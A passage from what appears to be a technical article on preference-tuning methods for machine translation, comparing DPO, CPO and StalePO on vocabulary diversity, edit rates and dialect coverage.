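As it improved, the tuned model used fewer formal, Sanskrit-derived words and more English words written in Hindi script, as the style guide required. Two of StalePO's three parts hold the model to a single frozen reference, so using one reference need not prevent a change of register, at least when the prompts include the style guide, as these did. SFT went the other way, and its overlap with the post-edits (BLEU) rose from 37.4 to 45.8 as it learned their wording.

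Dhaipule and colleagues included the token-level KL partly to prevent mode collapse, but they did not measure output diversity. A model that follows one style guide more strictly might vary its wording less, and the company would count that as a success.

### Vocabulary after preference tuning

Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026) directly measured vocabulary diversity after preference tuning. Their paper, *CLewR*, is mainly about the order in which a model sees preference pairs. They tuned Gemma2-9B to translate between English and six Romance languages and calculated the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which corrects for text length by averaging the share of distinct words over windows of fixed length.

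The table also gives the translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the human reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. A lower TER is better.

| Training | MATTR, from English | TER, from English | MATTR, into English | TER, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.87 | 91.3 | 83.15 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 69.10 | 102.9 | 78.97 | 61.8 |
| CPO | 83.15 | 54.4 | 82.64 | 51.2 |

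The translator's lexical diversity, measured by MATTR, fell by a fifth under DPO and hardly at all under CPO, but the edit rates make it doubtful that DPO's reference model caused the drop. A TER above 100 means that the output needs more edits than the reference translation has words, which suggests a serious fault such as repetition or extra text. Repeated text would also lower the MATTR. The same translations scored highly on another metric, COMET, which might happen if a correct translation came first and unwanted text followed. The untuned model's output was also poor, so some of its variety may have come from errors.

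The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model either. The row labelled DPO probably refers to DPO-Positive, a variant that discourages the chosen answer from becoming less likely, because the paper names that variant when describing its methods. CPO differs from DPO-Positive by having a likelihood term as well as no reference model.

Whether CPO or DPO-Positive scored higher also depended on the starting model. With Llama 3.1, CPO scored 1.5 BLEU for translation from English and DPO-Positive scored 31.5. With GemmaX2, which already specialised in translation, they scored 36.4 and 38.2. Dragomir and colleagues reported MATTR only for Gemma2, the model on which CPO had its clearest advantage.

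Even a sound MATTR score would not capture every loss of diversity. A model that always translates "auch" as "also", and never as "too" or "as well", can score highly if its other words vary. Detecting that loss would require sampling several translations of each sentence or counting each rendering across many sentences, as Vanmassenhove did. MATTR also does not show whether a translation is unusually literal or which dialect it uses. None of the comparisons of CPO, M²PO and StalePO described above tests dialect coverage.

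### One corpus and one reference model

The translation model in the critics' analogy is limited by its training data, like the systems Vanmassenhove studied, which lost vocabulary without any reference model. Its narrowness becomes a problem with the reference model only if a developer tunes it with DPO. Suppose its corpus was American, so that it writes "She rang as well" once in 100,000 translations instead of once in 10. The corpus would then affect DPO through the starting weights, the reference probabilities and, if the model writes its own candidates, the preference pairs. CPO replaces the reference with a uniform one, which changes only the reference probabilities. If no pair contains "rang", neither CPO's preference term nor its likelihood term directly makes the word more common.

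A second reference model trained on British text would not supply such pairs either. British translations in the training data would show the model the word in context, and a likelihood term would directly raise the word's probability. The analogy is therefore a clearer argument for collecting text from more varieties of English than for adding reference models.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that CPO damaged the model when the chosen answers were always human translations, while SFT on human translations did not. A developer with a small collection of British translations might therefore do better to start with SFT on them than to pair each one, as the chosen answer, with the model's American version.
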